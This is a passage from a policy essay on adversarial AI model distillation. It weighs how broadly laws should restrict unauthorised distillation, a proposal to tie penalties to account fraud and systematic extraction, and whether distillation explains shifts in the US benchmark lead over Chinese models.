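Broad restrictions would also hinder ordinary research and business. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of abusing distillation, but call the technique itself legitimate and useful. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) also describes it as a standard technique and treats authorisation as the key distinction. It focuses on systematic extraction by people who deceive the developer or get around the developer's access controls.

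Much of what researchers know about distillation comes from student models they trained themselves, as in the chemistry experiment. A rule that treated every student of another company's model as stolen property could discourage this work, including research that measures the dangers of distillation.

Lawmakers could avoid some of this by basing penalties on conduct that is already dishonest. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports action against adversarial distillation but warns against defining it by a breach of service terms, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. If a breach were enough for sanctions, a company could in effect widen a national security law by changing its terms. Maldonado would instead require both account fraud and systematic extraction.

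The argument for stronger measures rests partly on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Elbaum thinks it very likely explains a significant part of their progress, because they have too little computing power to discover everything by trial and error. But SCSP cautions that a shrinking American lead does not show that distillation is the cause. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. American agencies say the distillation campaigns were under way the whole time the lead was growing. That growth is hard to explain by distillation alone, though the lead might have grown faster without it.

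Maldonado's narrower test would not cover a paying customer who collects a small set of harmless answers under his own name, because he has committed no account fraud. A ban on all unauthorised distillation would cover him, but such customers are so hard to detect that the ban would mostly deter people who obey the law anyway.
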